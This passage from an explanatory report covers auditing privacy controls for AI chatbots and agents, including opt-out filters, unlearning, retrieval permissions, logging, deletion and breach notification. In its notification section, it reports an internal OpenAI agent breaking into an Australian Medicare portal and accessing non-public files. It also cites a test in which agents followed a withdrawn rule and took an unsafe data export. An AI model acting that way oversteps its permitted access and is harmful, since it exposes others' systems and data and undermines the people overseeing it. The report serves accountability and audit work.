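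Under its terms, Anthropic separates chats from user IDs before using them for training, but it also promises to stop using a person's stored chats if they change their mind. It could do both by keeping a coded link between the chat and the account, or by separating them only just before training. An auditor would need to find out which method Anthropic uses. If it keeps a coded link, the chats are not anonymous to Anthropic, and if it separates them late, it can't keep the promise for chats it has already separated.

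The last stage is the model itself. Anthropic tells users that their data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs that have already started. Suppose a run starts on 20 February, a user opts out on 1 March, and the company releases the model in June and offers it for a year. The company has kept its promise, but the user's chats still influence the model it is serving 15 months after they opted out.

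### A filter that misses one person in 200

Suppose that 20% of the million chatbot users in the earlier example, or 200,000 people, have opted out of training. If the filter works for 99.5% of them, the chats of the other 1,000 still go into training against their stated choice.

Testing the model's outputs would probably not reveal the mistake. An outsider would not have the chats to test for. A tester who had one chat from each of the 200,000 people would still struggle, even if they could run membership inference as well as Banaei and colleagues did with their best comparison model. At a 1% false-positive rate, that attack caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had been trained on once. If it worked equally well on chats, it would correctly flag 38 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 1,990 of the other 199,000.

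The tester couldn't identify the 38 or even tell that the filter had failed. A perfect filter would have produced about 2,000 false flags, give or take about 44 by chance, and the faulty one produces 2,028, which is within that range. Testing the chats as a collection is more sensitive when the model has trained on all of them, but here it has trained on only one in 200, which dilutes the signal by a factor of 200. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs, but the tester would need roughly half a million, because the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the dilution.

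An auditor inside the company can use a computer to match the full list of people who opted out against the account numbers in the training file, which would find all 1,000 mistakes. If the auditor has to check by hand, starting from the opt-out list takes fewer checks. Looking for about 600 randomly chosen opted-out users in the training file gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Picking people at random from the training file and looking up their settings takes about 2,400 checks for the same chance, because most people in the file never opted out.

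Both checks fail if the company removed the account numbers before the auditor arrived. The auditor could instead open test accounts, opt out, type a unique phrase into each and search for the phrases in the next training file. The calculation above assumes that the missed people are scattered at random, but a software fault usually affects people who have something in common, so the test accounts should differ in ways that might affect the filter. For example, if the filter fails only for people who opt out on a phone within an hour of an export, a test using 600 accounts opened on laptops will not detect the fault.

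### What the main providers promise

Mireshghallah and Li reviewed the terms of the main chatbot providers in September 2025 and concluded that all of them had moved to opt-out models favouring data collection. Anthropic had been the exception until that month, when it asked existing users to decide whether it could train on their chats. It told them that after 8 October they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude.

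It is debatable whether Anthropic's training on users' chats relies on consent or an opt-out. Its help pages describe training on chats that users "allow" it to use, while its consumer terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, permit training "unless you opt out". Under European law, consent depends on whether the user had to do something to agree, so an auditor would check what the screen showed users and whether the switch allowing training was already on.

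The retention periods in the table come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the pages already named. They apply to personal accounts as of December 2026.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini Apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts | Depends on the user's model-training setting | Happens while "Keep Activity" is on |
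| Effect of giving feedback after opting out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic may train on the conversation | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads |
| Other uses that an opt-out doesn't stop | Staff and contractors may read chats for security, support or legal reasons | Anthropic may use flagged chats to train safety models | Reviewers may read chats to protect Google, users and the public |
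| Usual retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training | 18 months by default; 72 hours if "Keep Activity" is off |
| Longer retention | De-identified chats, and chats needed for security or legal reasons | 2 years for flagged chats, 7 for their safety scores, 5 for feedback | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats and feedback |

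Most of what Mireshghallah and Li found still holds, but some details have changed. They reported that Anthropic kept feedback for 10 years, which the company has since cut to five. They also reported that Anthropic normally kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out. According to Anthropic's current page, the 30 days start when the user deletes the chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can be kept much longer. OpenAI has added an exception that lets it train on what people type in Trusted Access sessions, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even if they have turned training off.

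The feedback rule is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose someone discusses their medication with ChatGPT for an hour, then asks for a recipe and gives the answer a thumbs down because it contains nuts. They meant to rate only the recipe, but OpenAI may now train on the medication discussion too. Mireshghallah and Li call such practices deceptive, though OpenAI discloses the rule in its help pages, and engineers can learn little from a rating without the conversation that led to it. A warning next to the button would help users more than a sentence on a help page.

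Business customers get better terms, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on their data by default, but feedback can override that default too. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when an employee rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The employer can switch off the rating buttons, so an auditor of that employer should check whether it has done so.

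These exceptions make the filter harder to build and to audit. The software can't drop every chat from people who have opted out, because the company has reserved the right to keep some. If an auditor finds one of these chats in the training file, it may be there because of a fault, a thumbs down or a safety flag. The company needs to record why each one was included, or nobody will be able to tell whether it broke its promise or used an exception in its terms.

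Published terms are also only promises. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know what companies remove from chats before training on them, or how. Some hosts accepted requests marked for zero retention and apparently processed the contents anyway, so a provider's help page is not reliable evidence of what its software does.

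### Deletion and unlearning

An engineer can find and delete a chat in a database because it is stored in a known place, but deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training spreads the chat's influence across the model's weights, and later chats change the same weights, so nobody can look up one person's contribution and subtract it.

The Garante seems to have anticipated this in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to let people correct false information ChatGPT produced about them or, if correction was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered a form and an email address for requests.

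The one sure way to remove someone's influence is to train the model again without their data, which costs about as much as training it did the first time. Machine unlearning is the search for something cheaper. Its usual goal is a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the person's records. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full data, *x* the records to remove and *U* the unlearning procedure. A common definition requires, for every set *S* of possible models,

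Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same with the two procedures swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact, because the result is as if the company had never used the records. Larger values allow more of a trace to remain.

One exact method is to divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine their answers. With 20 parts, removing one person's only chat means retraining one model in 20, or 5% of the work. But the method doesn't help much with the faulty filter, because the 1,000 missed people would be spread across all 20 parts, about 50 in each, and the company would have to retrain every model. The method also lacks the advantages of a single model trained on all the data.

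Other methods adjust the finished model so that it no longer produces the text. These take less computation but are hard to verify. Unlearning, like differential privacy, is defined as a property of a procedure, so a test can show that it failed but not that it succeeded. A model may stop reproducing a passage in response to the tester's prompts but still give it an unusually high probability, and further training on related text can sometimes bring the passage back. Filtering the model's output takes even less computation but removes nothing from the model.

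Even exact unlearning guarantees less than many people would expect. If the man with the sick sister has his chat removed, the model may still contain information about her illness from a cousin's public post. If other people have downloaded the model, the developer can't change their copies. And if the developer used the old model's answers to train a new one, removing the chat from the old model does not remove its influence from the new one.

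A company can reasonably promise to delete a chat from storage by a certain date and leave it out of future training. If a model trained on that chat is still in service, the company shouldn't tell the user that it has "deleted your data" unless it explains that deleting the stored copy doesn't undo the training. For the same reason, filtering out a chat before training is far more useful than apologizing after a model has been trained on it.

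### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can prevent a working consent system from carrying out a user's choice. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats because they might be evidence in the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* had brought against the company. The order covered consumer accounts and customers using OpenAI's API. In September 2025, Mireshghallah and Li described the order as indefinite and noted that it exempted enterprise customers with zero-retention agreements.

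OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to hold some of the data it had already kept. It again promises in its current terms to complete deletion within 30 days, with an exception for legal reasons.

An auditor who checked OpenAI's deletion system in July 2025 would have found chats that should have been erased. Because a court order, rather than a fault, was the cause, the audit finding should have been about what OpenAI told its users. Someone deciding whether to type a secret that month needed to know that the delete button no longer worked as it had in April.

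The exemption also suggests that users are better protected when a company never stores their chats than when it plans to delete them later. A court can order the company to preserve chats awaiting deletion, but there is much less to preserve if the company never stored them.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The affected data also included names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante opened an investigation, temporarily blocked OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, and lifted the block subject to the conditions described above. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign.

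One of the Garante's findings shows what an examination of records can establish. OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interest to train its models, and the Garante asked for proof that it had decided this before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023. Its legitimate-interest assessment had no date, and OpenAI later said it had completed the first draft on that same day. The Garante therefore concluded that OpenAI couldn't show it had identified a legal basis before the launch.

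Testing ChatGPT's answers could not have produced that finding. But the finding concerns whether OpenAI could demonstrate what it had decided, and it leaves open whether a proper assessment in 2022 would have favoured OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had not applied to it on the launch date, and that the duty to identify a legal basis began only once people in the EU had discovered the service. The Garante answered that the duty began when OpenAI offered the service to them.

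On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision, including the fine, because the wrong regulator had made it. When a company's only EU base is in one country, that country's regulator normally leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, even for breaches that were already over. It did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the findings about legal bases and notices.

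In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what happened at the launch, because Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish base, which did not exist at the time. On that reading, a company under investigation by a dozen regulators could escape all of them by opening an office in one country. They doubt the court's reasoning and suggest that the question may need to go to the EU's highest court.

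The investigation still changed the product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the temporary block with getting OpenAI to publish a privacy notice and introduce a training opt-out within weeks. It also reports that no other European regulator had issued a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. A regulator's attention was enough to get the opt-out added, but checking that it works takes continued access to the company's systems, which the fine wouldn't have provided even if the court had upheld it.

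### Whether a weak form of consent is worth auditing

Many privacy scholars would say that checking whether people's choices take effect protects something of little value. In *Murky Consent* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that consent to data use is largely a fiction, because people don't read the notices and couldn't foresee the consequences if they did. Solove would have the law treat such consent as weak permission at best, and impose duties on companies regardless of what users click. An auditor who confirms that the settings work might then be crediting a company with permission it never really had.

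The argument is convincing about the 800,000 users who did nothing, but much less so about the 200,000 who opted out. Many of those who did nothing will not know that a company trains on their chats, so their inaction is poor evidence that they want it to. Those who opted out had to learn about the training, find the setting and change it, so what they wanted is clear. One can think consent is a bad way to justify using data and still think a company must respect a refusal.

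A company must therefore honour people's choices, but doing so is not enough. If the filter lets through 1,000 people's chats, the company has wronged them, whatever one thinks of consent in general. Even if the filter works perfectly, the auditor still has to ask whether the company should train on the other 800,000 people's medical questions, and whether it has done anything for people like the sister, who had no setting to change.

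If an audit looked only at the filter, a company could also improve its result by hiding the opt-out setting, because the filter can make fewer mistakes when fewer people opt out. An auditor can guard against this by asking a sample of ordinary users to turn off training on their data and recording how many succeed, how long they take and what they think they have prevented.

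## Technical and process controls: whether protections work day to day

An opt-out filter is one of many controls behind a company's privacy promises. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to 400 dental clinics, whose staff use it to ask questions about patients' notes. The company promises that no clinic can see another's notes, that its own employees open chats only to fix a reported problem, and that it deletes chats after 90 days. An auditor has to find out whether the company keeps these promises all year, including when nobody is checking.

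### Design and operation

The term "operating effectiveness" comes from financial auditing and refers to whether a control worked throughout a period. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, distinguishes it from design effectiveness in its internal controls standard, *AS 2201*. Under that standard, a control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed.

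Suppose a manager at the dental software company checks each month which employees can open chats, and removes anyone who no longer needs access. If the personnel department tells the manager who has left but not who has changed jobs, the control is poorly designed, because a support worker who moved to sales will keep their access however careful the manager is. If the manager has the right information but skipped the reviews in July and August, the control is well designed but did not operate in those months.

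The PCAOB ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough. In the example, the manager may say the reviews happened, and a signed list for June may support this. But only an auditor who repeats the June review with the original personnel data would discover that the manager signed the list without reading it.

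### Separating customers and documents

The assistant finds relevant notes with a search index. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the index finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's and sends them to the model.

Darapaneni and colleagues compare three ways to keep people from retrieving passages they should not see. The company can give each clinic a separate collection, which isolates the notes best but takes more storage and maintenance. It can label each passage with the people allowed to see it and search only the permitted ones, but it may have to relabel every passage if the rules change. Or it can search everything and remove forbidden passages before the model sees them. This method is the easiest to build but the weakest, because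 nothing else protects the patient if the filter fails. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries.

The dental company could sensibly combine two of these methods by keeping a separate collection for each clinic and using labels within it to show what receptionists and dentists may each read. The labels would have to be accurate, since the same survey reports that one group of defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

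*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a fixed gate that permits or denies each document before the model receives it. Leaving that decision to the model would be riskier, because a user might word a request in a way that gets the model to reveal a note. The gate doesn't use the request as input, so its wording can't affect the decision. But the gate applies its policy even when the policy is wrong, so if the policy lets receptionists read psychiatric histories, the gate will permit it every time.

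To test the separation between clinics, an auditor can open accounts at two test clinics, add an invented patient to one and ask about that patient from the other. Any customer with two accounts could do the same, so finding a failure here doesn't require a governance audit. But a clean result covers only the questions the tester tried. For better evidence, *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in large organisations, recommends logging each retrieval with the query, the user's identity, the decision, the documents and their versions, and a reason code. An auditor can then check whether each decision in a receptionist's entries was right. If a busy system's log contains a million approvals and no refusals, someone may have turned the filter off.

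The auditor should also find out what happens when the permission check fails. Microsoft states that its search service then returns an error rather than partly filtered results. The auditor can check a similar promise by disconnecting the staff directory in a test copy of the system and asking for a restricted note. The system should return an error, which is inconvenient for the clinic but much better than letting everyone see restricted notes.

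### What an agent may remember and do

An agent that remembers earlier sessions needs similar rules for its memory. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measured how often a memory search gave a model something the current user should not see. With no permission check, 82% of 100,000 contexts (the collections of text given to the model) contained forbidden items. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking the memories let none into 200,000 contexts, and they found permitted memories just as well as a design that checked afterwards. Because the two designs exclude forbidden items by construction, the experiment mainly confirms that the software followed its rules. It can't show whether a company's staff will assign the permissions correctly.

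A memory can also become wrong. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested how five memory systems handle a rule that an organisation has withdrawn. In one scenario, an old rule allowed staff to send personal information to outside vendors and a new rule forbade it. The researchers put both rules in memory, asked an ordinary question and checked whether the agent allowed the export.

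None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, one recorded it where the application couldn't see it, and others made it visible to the application but still returned the old rule. Two systems returned both rules and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

Asking the agent to export a test record would show more reliably whether the control works than checking the database alone. The old rule might be correctly marked as withdrawn in the database while the agent still follows it. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each memory when the agent reads it. The guard withheld withdrawn rules if the withdrawal mark was visible or the returned rules contradicted each other.

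Limits on tools determine what an agent can do with the data it finds. The dental assistant may need to read the appointment calendar and text a reminder to a patient's own number, but it has no reason to export the patient list. The software that carries out the agent's requests should enforce this limit, because the agent may misread or ignore a written instruction. An auditor can inspect the permissions on the agent's account, have the agent attempt a forbidden export of fictional patient records, and check that the log shows a refusal.

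### Encryption and isolated hardware

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, so a thief who steals a disk of encrypted notes gets nothing useful. It gives much less protection against an employee or intruder who uses a program that already has access to the key. An auditor who sees on a settings page that encryption is on therefore also needs a list of the people and programs that can use the key, and a record of when they used it.

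Search indexes make data harder to protect. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an ordinary similarity search needs readable vectors, and they cite research that recovered most of a passage's text from its vector. A company could encrypt its patient notes and still expose them by leaving the vectors unprotected. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, warns that weak logins or incorrect database permissions can expose vectors and passages to unauthorised users. Researchers have developed ways to search encrypted or isolated data, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that these protections commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding the right text.

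The confidential mode that some hosts offer uses hardware-isolated processing, which encrypts the memory of a protected area so that even the computer's owner can't read its contents. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software running in the protected area. Before sending a patient's note, a clinic's software can verify the signature and check whether the identified software matches a version that independent experts have examined.

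An outsider can therefore get direct evidence about this control without reading the company's files, which is an exception to the argument's fourth premise. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. The intruder at NEAR AI got in through such a flaw. The clinic also can't use an attestation to learn what happens to the note after it leaves the protected area.

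### Logging and keeping less data

Auditors rely on logs for evidence about most other controls, so they also have to check that logging works. OpenAI gives business customers a log of administrative events, such as someone creating an access key or adding a user. In November 2025, its engineers split a large service into smaller ones and failed to set a value that one of the new services needed to publish these events. According to OpenAI's incident report, an unrelated fault had disrupted its monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It discovered the problem on 19 February 2026, after a customer reported it.

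Engineers fixed the fault in under two and a half hours, but some events had been missing from the log for roughly three months. OpenAI could reconstruct part of what had happened from other databases, but not who had carried out each action or from which IP address. A customer investigating a theft might learn that someone had created a key in January, but not who created it.

To find the gap, an auditor would have had to start from the list of keys that existed and search that log for a record of each key's creation. Checking only entries picked from the log would have missed it.

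Good logs create their own privacy problem. If the dental company records every question, its log will contain questions such as whether a named patient's HIV treatment affects an extraction. After a year, the company will have a second collection of medical information, which engineers may read when fixing faults. A court could also order the company to preserve it, as one did with ChatGPT conversations.

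Darapaneni and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the problem:

- Record which passages the system retrieved, but replace their text with a hash, a short code computed from it. Anyone who has the original passage can compute the code again and confirm the match.
- Keep the full text only when the system refused a request or sent it for human review, or when the answer became a record, for example because someone relied on it for a decision.
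- Delete the text soon, and keep the rest of the entry for as long as the law requires.

They also recommend restricting who can read the logs and recording each time someone does.

These measures are sensible but have drawbacks. A hash is weak protection for a short detail like a telephone number, because someone can hash every possible number until one matches. Deleting text early can also make a leak impossible to investigate. If the dental company deletes text after 30 days and usually takes 60 to notice a problem, it will rarely be able to tell a patient what the assistant revealed. Before choosing a retention period, it should check how long past problems took to find. It should also try to find new ones faster so that it can keep less text.

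### Deletion on a schedule

The promise to delete chats after 90 days covers every copy. Darapaneni and colleagues list eight places where a generative system may hold information, including the conversation history, the agent's memory, the logs and the trained model. Companies often forget the semantic cache, which saves answers for reuse when someone asks nearly the same question. If a clinic deletes a patient's note, a saved answer based on it can still reach the next person who asks. The list also includes the temporary cache on the model provider's computers, which the dental company can't inspect, so it has to rely on a contract and attestation.

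The easiest way to test scheduled deletion is to find the oldest item in each place data is stored. If the cache contains a 140-day-old answer and no legal order requires the company to keep it, deletion has failed. A "completed" message from the deletion program is weaker evidence, because the program may never have covered the cache.

Deletion can leave traces even in a place the program covers. Many search indexes link each passage to similar ones, and a search follows these links. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) found that deleting a passage changed later searches, and that adding new passages did not undo the change. Overwriting a passage before deleting it made the change larger. Rebuilding the whole index gave the remaining documents correct links, but not the layout they would have had if the passage had never existed. These traces probably reveal much less than a saved answer, so the dental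 company should deal with its cache first.

### Staff access and approval of changes

Many companies let employees open chats only after they give a reason and get approval, and the access expires after a short time. To see whether this works at the dental company, an auditor can select some of the times employees opened chats and check whether the clinic had reported a problem beforehand. A support ticket that an employee created five minutes after reading the chat is a warning sign.

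The auditor also needs to know who can access the chats without using the support tool. An engineer who queries the database directly won't appear in the tool's log. *SoK* warns that employees in many organisations may have unrestricted access to all stored documents.

Change approval means that someone other than the author reviews a system change before it goes live. This can catch mistakes like OpenAI's missing setting if the reviewers check whether the new service still sends events to the log. An auditor should select changes from the record of what went live, rather than from the approvals, and check that each was approved.

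After a model provider updates its model, the dental assistant may begin to include more of a patient's history in its answers, even though the dental company has changed nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend treating the update as a change and rerunning the release tests. Because a provider may not announce an update, they also recommend running a fixed set of tests on a schedule and comparing the results with earlier ones.

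### Vendor contracts and checks

OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how people used its developer platform's website. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and on 25 November gave OpenAI the affected data. OpenAI published a notice the next day.

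The data included names, email addresses, account numbers and approximate locations, but no chats or passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for them.

OpenAI acted quickly once it had the data, but 16 days had passed since Mixpanel discovered the theft. An auditor can check whether a vendor's contract sets a deadline for handing over such data and whether the vendor met it. But the contract matters less if the vendor holds little personal data. Mixpanel could probably have counted visits using a random number for each user instead of names and email addresses, and the thief would then have learned far less.

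An auditor shouldn't rely on a company's own list of vendors, because the riskiest vendor may be one that a single team signed up for without telling anyone. Records of payments and of where the company's computers send data can reveal unlisted vendors. For each vendor selected, the auditor should ask what data it receives, whether it needs all of it, and when someone last checked its security.

### The Medicare notification

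Many laws require organisations to report breaches of personal data. The GDPR normally gives them 72 hours to tell the regulator after they become aware of a breach that may put people at risk. An organisation that takes months to notice a breach can therefore meet the deadline even though the people affected were uninformed all that time.

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Most of the dates in the table come from government emails and messages described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

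| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
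| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

The incident went undetected for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it by looking back through billions of agent runs, so its monitoring in June had evidently not alerted anyone. The Australian agencies had not noticed the incident either.

OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked in a "daily sweep". They found the email about 35 and a half hours after it arrived. The sweep was a reasonable control on paper, but it did not work as a daily check that week.

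According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. The government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force.

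The case is better evidence about notification than about harm to patients, because the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. A law like the GDPR, which covers only personal data, would probably not have required a report. Other laws may have gaps too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover some other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. An auditor may therefore be able to judge the company's notification only against the company's own policy.

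Organisations other than AI developers can also be slow to disclose incidents. The AI Incident Database dates an incident involving ChatGPT and applicants to a New South Wales housing programme to 12 March 2025. The state agency responsible disclosed it publicly on 6 October, nearly seven months later.

To audit notification, an auditor can measure how long the company took to notice each incident from the past year, decide whom to tell, and tell them. If there were few incidents, a drill is more informative. The auditor could give the dental company's security team an invented breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday and see how long the team takes to reach someone at each affected clinic who can act on the warning.

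### How many operations to check

Auditors often can't check every operation of a control by hand, so they take samples. Suppose an auditor randomly selects 59 occasions when the dental company's employees opened a chat, and finds a valid reason for each. By the same calculation as for a clean test of a model, the auditor can be 95% confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, the chance of finding no failures in the sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 occasions that chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion.

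Accountants use published tables for such calculations. The table below shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, using figures from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, as reprinted by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill.

| Occasions checked | No failures found | One failure found | Two failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
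| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The figures assume that the control operates many times. If a review happens only four times a year, the auditor can check all four instead of sampling. A sample must cover the whole period, because fifty-nine good results from March would not reveal that someone had switched the control off from November to February.

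A limit of 5% may be acceptable for approvals that managers give a few times a week, but it would be far too high for the filter that keeps receptionists from seeing restricted notes. If the assistant answers 200,000 questions a day and the filter fails on 4% of them, it fails 8,000 times a day. Software usually treats similar cases the same way, so the auditor can test a few cases of each kind and then check that nobody has changed the filter without approval. The PCAOB likewise considers an automated control generally less risky than one that depends on an individual, if the company's general controls over its computer systems are effective.

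Sampling works badly when a single failure could be a disaster. Suppose the dental company keeps its files in 1,000 online containers, called storage buckets, and one is open to the public by mistake. A random sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to check 950 to raise that chance to 95%. After 59 clean results, the auditor could correctly conclude that fewer than 5% of the buckets are open, but the open one might contain every patient's X-rays. A short program can check the settings of all 1,000 in minutes, so there is no good reason to sample.

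People outside a company can run complete checks of this kind on whatever it has left visible. Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses where AI software accepts requests. Only 2% had a standard web login. This shows that exposed endpoints without one are common enough to be worth checking for automatically, but not how many AI systems in general lack a login, because the researchers counted only systems that were already exposed.

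Checking every item avoids sampling risk, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a test of everything. The check can still reach a wrong conclusion for other reasons, a possibility the Australian standard-setter AUASB calls "non-sampling risk". For example, a program that checks a company's storage buckets might look for those open to the public and overlook one that a former contractor can still read. It might also work from a list that omits a bucket someone created in a different account. Comparing the list with the company's storage bills would help find the missing bucket.

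### Two sound controls that fail together

Suppose one of the clinics keeps its employees' sickness records in a folder on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and only the manager and a deputy can open the folder. If the clinic connects SharePoint to the assistant, and the assistant's index copies the documents without their access rules, a receptionist can ask the assistant why a colleague was away in May and get an answer. SharePoint's rules still protect the original documents, but they don't cover the copies the assistant reads. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), written by engineers who built such a system, warns that search indexes do not natively interpret SharePoint's permissions.

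The dental company might avoid this mistake by copying the permissions into the index too. But if the clinic's manager removes the deputy from the folder on Monday after a dispute, the deputy loses access in SharePoint immediately, while the index still has last week's permissions. Until the index is next updated, the assistant will still answer his questions about colleagues' illnesses.

The deputy could keep his access for months if nobody at the dental company knows how Microsoft's search service updates permissions. Microsoft says that in the May 2026 preview, a routine update picks up permission changes for documents that have their own permissions. If a document inherits its permissions from a folder or site, someone has to request a refresh.

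An auditor who tested the two controls separately would pass both. SharePoint denies the deputy access, and the index returns only documents whose stored permissions include the person asking. To find the fault, the auditor has to test them together by giving a test account access to a folder, revoking that access, and asking the assistant about the folder's contents every hour until it stops revealing them.

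In the project Microsoft's engineers describe, the customer accepted a limited delay. The engineers suggest updating more often for sensitive documents or whenever permissions change. Someone has to decide how long a delay is acceptable for sickness records. This decision is easy to overlook when the clinic manages the folder and the dental company manages the index, because each can truthfully say that its own control works.

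## Carrying out a full governance audit

In the SharePoint example, the clinic and the dental company each checked their own half of the system, so neither found the fault between the two halves. Anyone auditing the whole system has to decide what to judge it against and where it ends, then get evidence from companies that may not want to provide it.

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A hospital in California pays a software company for an assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts letters, such as referrals to specialists. A doctor should check each draft before signing it. The software company sends the record to a model that runs on the model developer's computers. From April to September 2026, the assistant drafted 78,000 letters. Testers examined the model and recommended keeping it, provided that doctors check the drafts. The hospital then hires an auditor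 to find out whether the whole arrangement protects patients.

### The stages of an audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) set out an early procedure for auditing AI systems, with ideas from aerospace, medicine and finance. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the system is for and whom it might harm, with little use of the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They identify the people responsible for each part and start listing the ways it could fail.
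3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the engineers and managers have produced.
4. **Testing.** They try out the system, starting with the failures that worry them most.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and decide what should change.

Raji and colleagues wrote for auditors who work inside the company that builds the system and who finish before it launches. Internal auditors can usually see any record they need. The hospital's auditor arrives six months after launch, and two other companies hold most of the records, so getting access is a separate stage of the audit. The auditor sets the audit criteria and the boundary of the system, negotiates access, gathers evidence, reports findings, and later checks whether anyone acted on them.

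Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, which records how a product changed and who reviewed each change. Raji and colleagues drew on this practice in 2020, and the idea remains very useful. With such a file, the hospital's auditor could quickly see when the software company began sending more of each patient's record to the model. Their suggestion that internal auditors help engineers write missing documentation is harder to defend, because someone who helped write a record is badly placed to judge it.

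### Laws that require audits or assessments

The auditor needs criteria specific enough that evidence could show the hospital has not met them. Some of these come from the law. Since 2005, HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has required hospitals to analyse the risks to their electronic patient records and periodically re-evaluate their safeguards. In the EU, the GDPR has required impact assessments since 2018 for high-risk uses of personal data, which usually include large-scale use of medical records. A hospital can do this work itself, so neither law guarantees an outside review.

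The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) announced more detailed rules in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), which would take effect on 1 January 2026. The rules require some businesses to assess privacy risks and some to have their cybersecurity audited.

Alston & Bird's *California Raises the Bar* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, lists the activities that require a business to assess risks, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated systems to make significant decisions about people. Before starting such an activity, the business must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits and record whether it will go ahead. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026. If an activity changes materially, the business has 45 days to update the assessment.

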